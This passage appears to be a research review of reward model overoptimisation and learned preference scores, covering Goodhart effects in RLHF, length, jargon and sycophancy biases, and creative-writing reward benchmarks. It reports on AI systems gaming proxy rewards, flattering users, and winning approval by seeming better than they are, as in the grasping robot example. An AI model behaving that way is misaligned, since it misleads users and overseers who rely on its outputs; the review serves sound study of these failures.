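Stiennon and colleagues also trained a series of models against an early version of their reward model, each with a different KL penalty, and asked labelers to compare the results with the posters' own summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse, until higher reward scores went with lower human preference. For a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics, the most heavily optimised model's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". This gives the rough gist of the post, but it is ungrammatical and misspelled.

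This is overoptimisation, a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Tracing the whole curve with human labels would have been very expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on those labels. Then they optimised a chat model against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

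They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the chat model writes n responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The KL divergence between the kept responses and the chat model's ordinary ones is log n − (n − 1)/n. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold score rose above its starting value by:

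best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

Here α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β describes how quickly the improvement wears off (this β is not the strength of the KL penalty). The table applies the best-of-n formula with invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Responses per prompt | KL divergence | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
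| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

The proxy score rises with each row of such a table, so a developer who watches only that score sees no reason to stop. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses and then tested it on 60,000, so the evidence for it goes beyond the results they used to choose it.

Noise in the proxy explains part of the gap between the two scores. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus a random error of equal variance. A response that scores two points above average on the proxy will then average only one point above average on the gold score, because selecting for high proxy scores also selects for positive errors. This kind of noise makes the proxy overstate the improvement, but more optimisation would still improve the text.

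Quality falls only if the link between the two scores breaks down. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers are always better in the comparisons, a reward model can learn that longer is better without limit. Optimisation then produces answers longer than any in the data, where the extra words no longer help. They had seen this in other experiments with InstructGPT, where optimised models wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been preferable.

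Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A larger chat model gained less from training but did not overoptimise more. The KL penalty did not change the gold score at any given distance from the starting model, so it only had the effect of stopping training early, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. They also calculated, under simplifying assumptions, that collecting new comparisons and refitting the reward model several times during training should raise the final gold score.

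In this design the gold model is correct by definition, so annotator error cannot cause any of the failures. The curve therefore shows only the reward model's errors and the effects of optimising against them. Real annotators can add further errors.

### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their mathematical model, the quality of responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s. If a developer has M comparisons and lets the chat model move a KL divergence of at most K from its starting point, the average gain in quality cannot exceed:

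s × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here p is the probability that a given response is relevant to the prompt. The formula uses the smaller of two quantities, one limited by how far the model can move and the other by the number of comparisons, so increasing only the larger one does not help.

They tested the prediction about M, the number of comparisons, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score a proxy could reach rose in line with the square root of log M, which accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation. Increasing the comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, multiplies that quantity by only 1.4. When the team added noise that reversed a third of the labels, the pattern held, though less tightly. Log M without the square root fitted almost as well, and slightly better in two of the noisy tests, so the diminishing returns are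 better established than the exact formula. The experiments used no human labels, and the team selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a chat model.

### Stories written for a learned judge

The newest evidence concerns creative writing, where no automatic check can determine which text is right. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied reward models that write their verdicts as text, sometimes after writing out their reasoning. They used pairs of Reddit stories written to the same prompt and counted the story with more votes as better. Their gold model, a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on 21,000 of these pairs, picked the higher-voted story in 79% of new pairs.

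The team then trained smaller judges on the gold model's labels and used each judge to train a chat model. For every prompt, the chat model wrote two new stories, the judge picked one, and the chat model was trained on that choice by direct preference optimisation. During training, the small judge and the gold model each compared successive versions of the chat model, and the team converted each judge's choices into a separate set of Elo ratings.

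One run trained a 4-billion-parameter chat model using a judge of the same size that reasoned before answering. Between training steps 320 and 460, the judge's rating of the chat model rose from 1808 to 1972, while the gold model's rating of it fell from 803 to 501. A 302-point fall means that the gold model would choose the earlier version's story about 85% of the time. Single readings are noisy, since 76 points of the fall came in the last ten steps, but the two ratings clearly moved in opposite directions.

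The judges that reasoned were more accurate on the fixed set of human stories, but the judges that gave only a verdict produced the chat model with the higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched settings. In a separate test, a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better chat model than a later version of the same judge with 82.3% accuracy. A developer who picks the judge that is most accurate on a fixed test can end up with worse stories, perhaps because the chat model soon writes stories unlike those in the test.

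Training penalised the model for moving away from the starting model. The weakest penalty tested gave the highest gold rating, so a weak penalty doesn't necessarily lead to overoptimisation.

These results depend on a gold model that imitates Reddit votes on human stories and may be wrong about machine-written ones. Because it is also a verdict-only judge from the same model family (Qwen3) as the judges under test, it could have favoured the verdict-only side. Raychev and colleagues used a larger Qwen3 model to compare 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of training. It picked the verdict-only story 42 times, no better than chance. No person rated any of the new stories, so the experiment can't show that readers would have noticed a decline or agreed about which stories were best.

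### Loss of variety

The stories also became alike in style under both kinds of judge. In one setting, Raychev and colleagues found that 94% of the chat model's stories had the same opening line when its gold rating peaked.

Preference training can lead many stories to start the same way without anyone intending it. A judge, human or machine, compares two stories written to one prompt. A good opening line helps each story that has it, and the judge never sees that hundreds of other stories share it. A reader of one story may be happy with the line, while an editor reading fifty submissions would object to the repetition at once, but comparisons made one prompt at a time don't record that objection.

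When the KL penalty is weak, optimisation can then turn a small advantage into a large one, so that an opening line that scores slightly higher replaces nearly all the others, as the optimal-policy formula implies. Raychev and colleagues also cite a 2025 finding by Chung and colleagues that optimising for the share of comparisons won can reduce stylistic variety in creative writing.

The garbled Reddit summaries from 2020 had the same fault. The phrase "stubbornly postponees" appears in the summary about gymnastics and in one about a password left on a work computer, and "negatively effecting" appears in those two and a third about scars.

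A law firm may want every contract summary to open the same way so that its lawyers know where to look. But sameness across stories is a defect, and a model trained to win one comparison at a time gets no signal to treat summaries and stories differently.

### Length

The models that Stiennon and colleagues trained wrote longer summaries as training went on, and longer summaries can cover more of a post. When the team adjusted for length, the share of comparisons the models won fell by about 5 percentage points, but the larger model still beat the posters' summaries about 65% of the time. Length explained about a third of the larger model's advantage over the imitation model of the same size.

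When annotators compared two summaries from the larger preference-trained model, they chose the longer one 56% of the time. The reward model scored the longer one higher 60% of the time, so it seems to have learned the annotators' preference for length and exaggerated it only slightly.

A more direct test gave a different result. Labelers made small edits to improve summaries, and other people then compared the versions before and after. Overall, people preferred the improved version 84% of the time, and the reward model scored it higher 83% of the time. When the improvement made the summary shorter, people still preferred it 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time. These shorter versions helped separate a preference for content from a preference for length, which lead to the same choice in ordinary pairs when the longer summary contains more information,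 as it often does.

Whether the extra length is a fault depends on the task. When the same models, trained on Reddit posts, summarised news articles, their summaries were about half as long as those of models trained on news summaries. Labelers' scores for the news summaries rose with length, and Stiennon and colleagues thought their models would have done better by writing more.

### Pairs of answers that differ in one feature

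Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, extended this kind of test to five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add more of one feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. In the jargon version of an answer about exercise, for instance, healthy blood pressure becomes "hemodynamic homeostasis". They compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, so that any quirks of GPT-4o's rewriting would be in both.

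For each feature, the researchers made 100 such pairs and collected three human judgements on each pair. Crowd workers in the United States and Britain judged four of the features. The researchers judged vagueness themselves because those questions were about language-processing research and needed expert knowledge. They then ran the pairs through four open reward models, all trained on the same large collection of preference data.

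People chose the longer answer in 34% of pairs, while the reward models scored it higher in 60%. For jargon, the figures were 21% and 48%. The reward models also scored the vague answer higher in about 61% of pairs, far more often than the experts chose it. Across all five features, a reward model's choice differed from the human majority's in 39% of pairs.

The team also measured how strongly the difference in a feature between two answers correlated with which answer won. A correlation of 1 would mean that the feature settled every choice, and 0 would mean that it made no difference. The average was +0.36 for the reward models, which moderately favored these features, and −0.12 for people, who slightly disliked them.

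The training data may explain how this happened. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs where only one answer used jargon, annotators preferred that answer 54% of the time. People who know a subject are likely to write answers with both better content and more technical terms, so annotators may have chosen these answers for their content. A reward model trained on such pairs can't easily distinguish a preference for content from a preference for jargon. When the experiment changed only the vocabulary, people chose the version with jargon about one time in five. For jargon, the fault therefore seems to lie mostly with the reward model, which learned from a coincidence in the data. Bharadwaj and colleagues note that Singhal and colleagues had earlier found that length correlated with the labels in preference datasets, so the same explanation may apply to length.

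Lists are different because people did want them. In training pairs where only one answer had a list, that answer won 65.5% of the time. In the controlled pairs, the reward models scored the answer with the list higher about 90% of the time, and people chose it about as often. But the questions were single sentences that users had put to chat models on a public comparison site. Lists suit many questions of that kind, such as one asking for the benefits of exercise. A reward model that learned from them to favor lists in general could also score a condolence note higher for using bullet points, though few people would want to receive one.

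### Sycophancy

To test sycophancy, Bharadwaj and colleagues wrote 100 questions that contained an opinion, such as one suggesting that modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques. Each question had a pair of answers, only one of which validated the user's view and echoed their wording. They told GPT-4o not to overdo the flattery.

People chose the agreeable answer about half the time. The four reward models scored it higher slightly less often, so they did not exaggerate how often people prefer agreement. But they were poor at predicting when people would prefer it. They disagreed with the human majority on 41% of pairs, and choosing at random would have produced disagreement on 50%.

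The exaggeration appeared in AI feedback. The team also asked three commercial chat models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to pick the better answer, and the models picked the agreeable one in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs. A developer who replaced human comparisons with choices like these would reward flattery well beyond what these annotators wanted.

Human feedback can also reward sycophancy. If half of all people like being agreed with, training on their votes rewards agreement in half of these cases, whether or not the user is right. The experiment used single questions, and Bharadwaj and colleagues note that sycophancy may look different in longer conversations, where a user can push back against an unwelcome answer. They did not train a chat model on these scores, so their results don't measure how much sycophancy such training would add.

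### Approval that a text has not earned

These tests count the human majority as correct, so they can't detect a text that wins approval by seeming better than it is. Gao and colleagues name this as a separate source of overoptimisation that their experiment leaves out, and give the example of a robot hand trained on human feedback that learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. In such a case the reward model may predict the annotators' choices perfectly, but the labels already contain the error, and optimisation will produce it in more ways.

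For text, the risk should be greatest when annotators can't check what they read. Ouyang and colleagues reported a drop in made-up information on tasks where the prompt contained the source, so labelers could compare the answer with it. They have much less to check an answer against when it concerns an unfamiliar field. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements may escape penalties because they are harder to prove false. Their judges of vagueness were experts, who usually chose the specific answer. Non-experts might well have chosen the broad one, which sounds comprehensive and contains little that anyone could show to be wrong.

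Researchers can have annotators judge a model's answers before and after training, using questions whose answers the researchers can verify but the annotators can't. If approval rises and correctness doesn't, the model has become more persuasive but not more accurate. The InstructGPT evaluation and the five-feature test didn't make this comparison, so they don't show how much of the approval for trained models comes from persuasiveness without greater accuracy.

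### Correcting the reward model

If a reward model has learned from coincidences in its data, adding counterexamples should help. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the losing answer, and kept the same winner. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each feature. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

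| Feature | How often the reward model favoured it | Disagreement with people | 95% interval for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, while scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. Nearly all of the improvement was in vagueness and jargon. For the other three features, the interval for the change includes zero, so agreement with people may not have changed.

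The reward models favoured longer answers less often after retraining, but their judgements of which long answers were too long did not clearly match people's any better. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the small rises for structure and sycophancy to overcorrection, since before retraining the reward models had not favoured those features more than people did.

In the new examples, the feature is always in the losing answer, so the reward model learns to penalize it whatever the prompt. That is reasonable for vagueness in answers to research questions, which the team chose because they call for detail. It is riskier for agreement, because a general penalty on validating the user's feelings could also lower the score of a condolence note in which the writer tells a widow that her anger is reasonable.

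## Tests of whether learned scores recognise good writing in each genre

A reward model can match people's preferences about length and flattery and still be unable to tell a good poem from a dull one. To test for this, researchers need pairs of texts and a verdict on which text in each pair is better. Some teams have hired trained annotators to judge the pairs, while others have used existing choices by readers, editors and juries, such as votes for a story or the award of a prize. The standard of good writing differs between these sources, so the same reward model can do well on one test and badly on another.

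### Expert verdicts on texts without obvious mistakes

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) asked whether learned scores recognise anything besides mistakes. Their test, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 pairs of texts in English and 600 in Chinese. Two creative-writing instructors planned prompts in 51 categories, including eulogies, product manuals and martial-arts fiction, and the team grouped these categories into eight genres. Twenty chat models each wrote five responses to every prompt. An automatic screen then discarded about 15% of the responses for bad grammar, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the prompt.

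Eleven annotators, four for English and seven for Chinese, scored the remaining responses from 0 to 3 after eight hours of training. A 3 meant creative and fit to publish, a 2 competent but predictable, a 1 formulaic and a 0 unusable. The team kept a pair if at least two of three annotators favoured the same response, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths did not differ too much. Random guessing would pick the favoured response in half of the pairs.

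Four reward models that score a text directly averaged 52.7% accuracy, and fourteen chat models asked to choose the better text without special training averaged 53.9%. Generative reward models that reason before they judge reached 81.8%. Ying and colleagues conclude that current preference training mainly teaches models to detect errors, and suggest that judging style may require reasoning first.

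### One model behind the headline

The results for each reward model give a different picture.

| Reward model | How it judges | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | directly | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | directly | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | directly | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| AceMath-7B | directly | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | after reasoning | 81.8% | 73.3% |
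| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | after reasoning | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | after reasoning | 56.8% | 50.3% |

The 81.8% is a single model's result in English. The three generative models average about 65% over both languages, or 58% without the best one. The weakest of them did worse than RM-Mistral-7B, a direct scorer, in both languages. Reasoning made no consistent difference among the chat models either. OpenAI's o3, at high reasoning effort, got 48.1% of the English pairs right, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, which isn't a reasoning model, got 68.7%. RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B does well on this test, but the comparison doesn't show that reasoning is the cause.

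The average for direct scorers also has problems. Nvidia built AceMath-7B to judge mathematics, so its failure on poetry is weak evidence about reward models meant for prose. Its English results also match those of Skywork-Gemma-2-27B to the decimal in seven of the eight genres, although the two models' Chinese results differ. Models so different in size and purpose are unlikely to agree so exactly, so one of the rows probably contains a copying error. Leaving both models out raises the average to 55.8%. "Near chance" describes that average fairly, but not every model in it. RM-Mistral-7B scored 62.6% on 1,200 pairs, where random guessing would land within about 3 points of 50% nineteen times in twenty.

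The pairs are less closely matched in length than the design suggests. The preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, with medians of 962 and 792. Length therefore remains a possible cue, and many reward models responded to it in the tests in the previous section.

The agreement rule also removes fewer pairs than it seems to. When three people each prefer one of two texts, at least two of them always agree, so the rule excludes only some pairs with tied scores. The one-point gap is stricter. The preferred English texts scored 2.9 on average and the rejected ones 1.6, so the test consists mostly of clear cases and leaves out close calls between two accomplished poems. The models' low scores are more worrying as a result, because the models missed differences that were plain to the annotators. But some of those differences may be ordinary faults, since the description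 of a 1 includes answers in the wrong language or with a subheading on every paragraph.

The scale also rewards originality in every genre. It describes a 2 as a text that is good but predictable, and gives a competent product manual as an example. Annotators also had separate criteria for each genre, which for functional documents included completeness and a conventional format. Still, someone assembling a wardrobe wants the competent manual, and a reward model that ranked it above a more original one could score lower on this test.

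### Differences between genres

Ying and colleagues stress how much accuracy varies by genre, with individual models ranging from 18.2% to 81.8%. Among the direct scorers, both figures come from Chinese poetry, where AceMath-7B scored 18.2% and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B scored 81.8%. The percentages fit a set of only 11 pairs, of which one model got 2 right and the other 9. Random guessing would give a result at least that far from half about one time in fifteen. The team tested 21 models on several genres about this small, so a few extreme results were likely even if all genres were equally hard.

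The English scripts and poems give better evidence of a real difference. On scripts, 13 of the 14 chat models agreed with the annotators less than half the time, while all 14 agreed at least half the time on poems. Judging by the percentages, there were only about 23 pairs of scripts and 25 of poems, and chat models tend to resemble one another, so these are not 14 independent tests. But the chat models do seem to share preferences in scripts that differ from the annotators'. If a developer used them for AI feedback on scripts, training could move the writing away from what trained readers want. All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

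Eulogies and apology letters are the closest things in the test to a condolence note. The results group them in one genre with meeting minutes and academic abstracts, so there is no separate figure for them.

### Training a judge on Reddit votes

None of the reward models in that test had been trained on these annotators' verdicts. A model trained on verdicts like the ones it must predict might do much better. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LitBench*, using votes on stories from the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts.

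Older stories have had more time to collect votes, so the team paired two stories only if the one with more votes had been posted later. Each story needed at least 10 votes, and the two totals had to differ by at least 25%. The longer story had more votes in 65% of the resulting pairs, so the team removed pairs until this was true of only half. This left 43,827 training pairs from before 2023 and 2,480 test pairs from 2023 onwards.

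The best reward models trained on these pairs, one that scores each story and one that picks the better of two, both predicted the winner 78% of the time. Without such training, the best judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73%, and small open models reached 56–60%. Choosing pairs carefully helped more than adding more of them. A small reward model trained on over a million pairs not balanced for length levelled off at about 70% and strongly favoured the longer story.

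Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs to see what the voters liked. Winning stories often had an unexpected twist or a good joke, while many losing ones were dry or hard to follow. Grammatical mistakes rarely seemed to determine which story won. So a model trained on preferences can learn to do more than detect errors if the preferences in its data reflect other qualities too.

When the team had a reward model write out reasoning before choosing, its accuracy fell to 72%, whereas Ying and colleagues' conclusion would predict a rise. The model had learned to reason by imitating explanations from GPT-4.1, so poor explanations might have caused the drop. In Raychev and colleagues' later experiments on Reddit stories, judges that reasoned were more accurate on human-written pairs. Together, the three studies don't support a general rule for or against reasoning.

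The reward model was less useful outside Reddit. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model scored them. When 46 British and American crowd workers compared the highest- and lowest-scoring stories for each prompt, they chose the higher-scoring story 57% of the time and the other 41% of the time, a modest margin for the top and bottom of a ranking of 64. Machine-written stories may differ less in the ways the reward model had learned to detect, or the crowd workers may have had different tastes from Reddit voters, whom Fein and colleagues describe as disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged.

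### What programs, written criteria and trained models can predict

A reward model trained on votes can predict them without anyone knowing what it responds to. A developer who wants to write down the standard behind those votes would need to know how much of the model's accuracy a list of criteria could match. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, measured this in code, mathematics, law, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour.

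Their dataset, CreativePreferences, contains 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgements, arranged into 42 prediction tasks. The team asked nobody to compare texts for the study. Instead they recorded what had happened to each text, such as whether a conference accepted a paper, whether an editor put an article on the homepage, or how many people voted for a joke. They then built three kinds of predictor for these outcomes:

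- Programs check the text automatically. A program can run a piece of code's tests, or measure how a story divides into paragraphs.
- Written criteria are added to the programs. Language models propose criteria, in some cases after seeing examples of successful and unsuccessful texts. Another language model scores every text on each criterion, and a trained model combines the scores. For stories, one criterion is whether the prose reads aloud without stumbles.
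- The full model is a language model of 8 billion parameters trained on the texts and their outcomes, with or without the criterion scores. It can use any pattern in the text, whether or not anyone could describe it.

The team reports accuracy as AUC, which is the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen successful text above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. They call the difference between the full model and the written criteria the articulability gap. To compare tasks, they calculate the share of the predictable preference that the criteria recover:

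share in words = (AUC of programs and criteria − 0.5) / (AUC of full model − 0.5)

For votes on Reddit stories, the share is 0.165 / 0.292, or 57%. The table gives the shares for this and some other tasks, calculated from the reported AUCs.

| Outcome to predict | Programs | With written criteria | Full model | Share in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for a Reddit story | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |
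| Citations of a research paper | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |
| Votes for a mathematics answer | 0.575 | 0.640 | 0.688 | 74% |
| Votes for a Reddit joke | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
| Accepted answer to a coding question | 0.639 | 0.733 | 0.764 | 88% |
| Agency reply to a public comment | 0.711 | 0.791 | 0.832 | 88% |
| Place on a news homepage | 0.643 | 0.729 | 0.740 | 95% |

Spangher and colleagues conclude that written criteria can capture at least 85% of shared preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, compared with 61–85% in creative writing, peer review and humour. These figures are for the median task in each field, and some tasks fall well below them. In mathematics, for example, the criteria capture 90% or more for three tasks but only 74% for votes on answers.

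The names of the fields can also mislead. The share for law comes from two tasks about public comments on proposed American regulations, which test whether the agency replied and whether it changed the rule, so it doesn't measure the quality of a contract summary. The team withdrew a third task, on patents, after finding that its data gave away the answer. Creative writing includes a task on whether moderators removed a post, for which the criteria recover only 27%, and a task on Wigleaf's annual list of very short stories, for which there is no gap. The gap calculations cover 28 of the 42 tasks.

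### Whether humour can be put into words

Spangher and colleagues call humour highly articulable, but also group it with creative writing and peer review as less easy to put into words. Both descriptions rest on the middle humour task's share of 85%, which is exactly on the line between the two groups. "Highly articulable" is the better description, because the task's gap of 15% is close to the 14% the team reports for code in one comparison of fields, and far from the 34–39% for creative writing and peer review.

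Programs can check much less about humour than about code. They recover about 30% of what is predictable about humour, and written criteria supply most of the rest. Two of the strongest criteria for jokes are misdirection followed by a reveal, and how shareable the joke is. The first describes how a joke works, but the second comes close to asking the judge to guess the votes. Some of the 85% may therefore reflect a language model's knowledge of what spreads online rather than of what makes a joke funny.

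### Cues unrelated to quality

A gap shows unstated taste only if the full model predicts outcomes from the quality of the writing, rather than from cues such as a popular topic, a moderator's notice left in the text or the year of posting. Spangher and colleagues searched for such cues in several ways. In one test they scrambled the order of the words, because a model that can still predict outcomes from scrambled text can't be relying much on how well it was written. They then deleted the cues, compared texts within groups that shared them, or adjusted the scores for them.

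The strictest version of the test removed from the full model's score everything that a linear fit to the measured cues could explain. With 70 cues removed, the AUC for story votes fell from 0.792 to 0.737, still well above the 0.665 for written criteria. But only three of the 13 full models tested this way stayed above the criteria, one of them by just 0.005. For joke votes, the full model fell to 0.641, below the criteria's 0.721.

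The team calls this control deliberately conservative. A longer story may be better because it does more, and removing everything connected with length removes that merit too. They therefore treat the other ten results as uninformative about the gap, not as evidence against it. That is reasonable, but only the gaps for story votes and paper citations have firm support under the strictest control. The claim that gaps exist in every field depends on the weaker controls.

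### Criteria that nobody proposed

The gap might also arise because the search missed some criteria, since a criterion that no one thought of is counted as one that no one could state. The team used four methods to propose criteria and repeated some searches over several rounds. For story votes, increasing the number of criteria from 8 to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the curve was levelling off at about 0.668.

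To estimate what they had missed, they borrowed a method that ecologists use to count unseen species. If most animals in the latest catch belong to known species, few species are left to find. Let G be the improvement in AUC from the criteria found so far in the search, and μ the fraction of the last round's proposals that were new. The value still undiscovered should then be at most:

G × μ / (1 − μ)

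If the search had added 0.01 and half of the last proposals were new, undiscovered criteria could add at most another 0.01. This limit assumes that searches find the valuable criteria first. For story votes, a single missed criterion would have to add at least 22 times as much as the most productive round of the search to close the gap. For four other tasks, including press coverage and the BBC's most-read list, the limit is high enough that undiscovered criteria could close the gap.

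The team checked the limit by stopping past searches early and seeing how much the later rounds added. According to a footnote, the limit held at all 30 stopping points, but in an appendix table it failed after the first round for the BBC list, where the limit was 0.007 and later rounds added 0.018. It held in the later rounds of both searches in that table, which is when the team relies on it.

No expert wrote a rubric for this study, and no statistical limit can replace one. A fiction editor might write criteria that none of the four methods would produce. The result also depends on which model applies the criteria. With the same 45 criteria for stories, the AUC ranged from 0.619 with the weakest judge model to 0.660 with the strongest.

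Finding words for what makes a text good may be easier than applying them. Two annotators read texts that the full model had rated much higher than the criteria did, and they could often name what these texts had in common, such as clear writing, a twist or a new idea. When the team ranked 7,236 machine-written stories, the criteria ranked stories higher for escalation, payoff and dialogue, while the full model ranked them higher for rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice. A training rubric could include all these familiar writing-class terms and still give poor scores if the judge can't recognise subtext. Nobody asked readers which of these stories they preferred, so the full model's rankings of machine-written fiction remain untested.

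### Popularity and expert selection

The share that criteria can express in words is a fraction of what the full model can predict, which can be far less than what people know. For paper acceptance, the models in the study used only each paper's abstract and some details about it, and the best AUC was 0.777. Predicting acceptance from the recommendations of half of a paper's reviewers gave an AUC of 0.881. The reviewers had read material that wasn't given to the models, so we can't tell how much of the reviewers' judgement could be expressed as criteria.

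The same problem affects the finding that experts' selections are easier to put into words than popular votes. For Wigleaf's list of the best very short stories, the criteria predict the editors' choices about as well as the full model does, but both predict them poorly, with AUCs of 0.605 and 0.593 respectively. Their similar performance therefore doesn't show that either captures the editors' standard.

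Gaps also tend to be larger where more people take part in the judgement, with a correlation of 0.46 over 28 tasks. Spangher and colleagues read this as a sign of collective tacit knowledge, the sociologist Harry Collins's term for norms that a group shares without stating them. But votes and citations also measure attention. The team cites experiments by Salganik and colleagues in which people judged the same cultural works differently depending on what they saw of others' choices. A full model could learn which subjects were getting attention, and that would widen the gap even if the crowd shared no standard of quality. The study has data on individual judges only for peer review, so it can't distinguish a shared standard from a mixture of different tastes.

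### What professional writers count as creative

None of these tests had experts and a crowd judge the same stories, so they don't directly measure how often the two agree. The closest evidence is from research papers, where Spangher and colleagues ranked their criteria by how well each predicted citations and again by how well each predicted prizes. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.47. Attention, as measured by citations, overlaps with expert esteem, as measured by prizes, but a reward model trained on one would predict the other poorly.

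In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) recruited 26 professional writers to read short passages, half from *New Yorker* fiction and half written by the open models OLMo and OLMo-2. The writers gave 8,618 ratings of individual expressions. An expression counted as creative if it was original, made sense by itself and fitted its context.

The team compared these ratings with n-gram novelty, an automatic measure of how rarely a run of words occurs in a very large body of text. The writers were more likely to call an expression creative when its wording was rare. But in about 91% of their ratings of the most novel expressions, they did not call the expression creative. Some of their favourites used ordinary words, such as "knowing that he wouldn't", which one writer praised for its blunt insight into a character. GPT-5's phrase about a whisper that "embarrassed the chairs"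 was very novel, but one writer judged that it didn't fit its context. In the open models' passages, rarer expressions were less likely to fit their context, while the human passages showed no such pattern.

The professionals often disagreed about which expressions were creative. About 9% of ratings of the most novel expressions were "creative", and at least one writer gave that rating to 21% of the expressions. The second figure would have been 9% if the writers had always agreed, and about 24% if each had judged independently at the same rate. The team reports an agreement score of 0.78 for originality, but that score gives equal weight to agreement that a phrase is ordinary, and most phrases were ordinary. Agreement may be better on whole works. Fein and colleagues cite a 1982 study by the psychologist Teresa Amabile in which expert writers agreed closely when they ranked poems and prose.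 A reward model that scores whole stories might therefore have a more stable expert standard to learn from than one that scores phrases.

Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, gave 28 language models the beginning of a professional writer's story and compared the writer's next sentence with the one each model wrote. Sui measured how surprising each whole sentence was to that model, using the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each token. The writer's sentence was typically two to four times as surprising as the model's own.

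Part of that difference comes from the method, because a model gives high probability to text drawn from its own distribution. Sui therefore also measured how much the earlier story helped the model predict each sentence, beyond what it could predict from the sentence's own opening words. The models' sentences were still more predictable from the story than the human writers' sentences were. The difference was larger for *New Yorker* fiction than for stories from writing workshops, and larger in models tuned to follow instructions than in the same models before tuning. That tuning usually includes both imitation and preference training, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

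Sui also found that more surprising text tended to get higher scores for quality, with smaller benefits at the extremes. That fits both the Reddit voters' liking for twists and the professionals' dislike of novelty that doesn't make sense in context. Both groups seem to value surprise, but a Reddit twist may depend on the last line of a plot, while the phrase about a man who wouldn't is surprising because of what it reveals about his character. A reward model trained on Reddit votes could learn to give high scores to twists but not to phrases like this one.

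## Experiments that tell the evaluator the purpose, the audience or the criteria

In the vaccine example, stating whether the user was skimming or studying raised the share of users who got a suitable answer from at most 60% to at least 95%. That calculation assumed the reward model takes the stated purpose into account, which real reward models don't always do. Researchers have tested how well they do it, and have also tried supplying the missing standard as a community's voting record, a written list of criteria, or one person's past choices.

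### Judging the same pair for different purposes

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, divide the evaluator's job into two steps. The evaluator settles on a context, meaning a statement of what the text is for or what matters in it, and then judges the two responses in that context. Write Δ(c) for the true difference in quality between the responses in the real context c, Δ̂ for the reward model's estimate of it, and ĉ for the context that the evaluator assumed. The error then has an upper limit:

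|Δ(c) − Δ̂(ĉ)| ≤ |Δ(c) − Δ̂(c)| + |Δ̂(c) − Δ̂(ĉ)|

The right-hand side is the sum of the model's error when it uses the real context and the change in its estimate when it uses the wrong one instead. If a reward model were perfectly accurate in every context, the only remaining problem would be finding out what the user wants.

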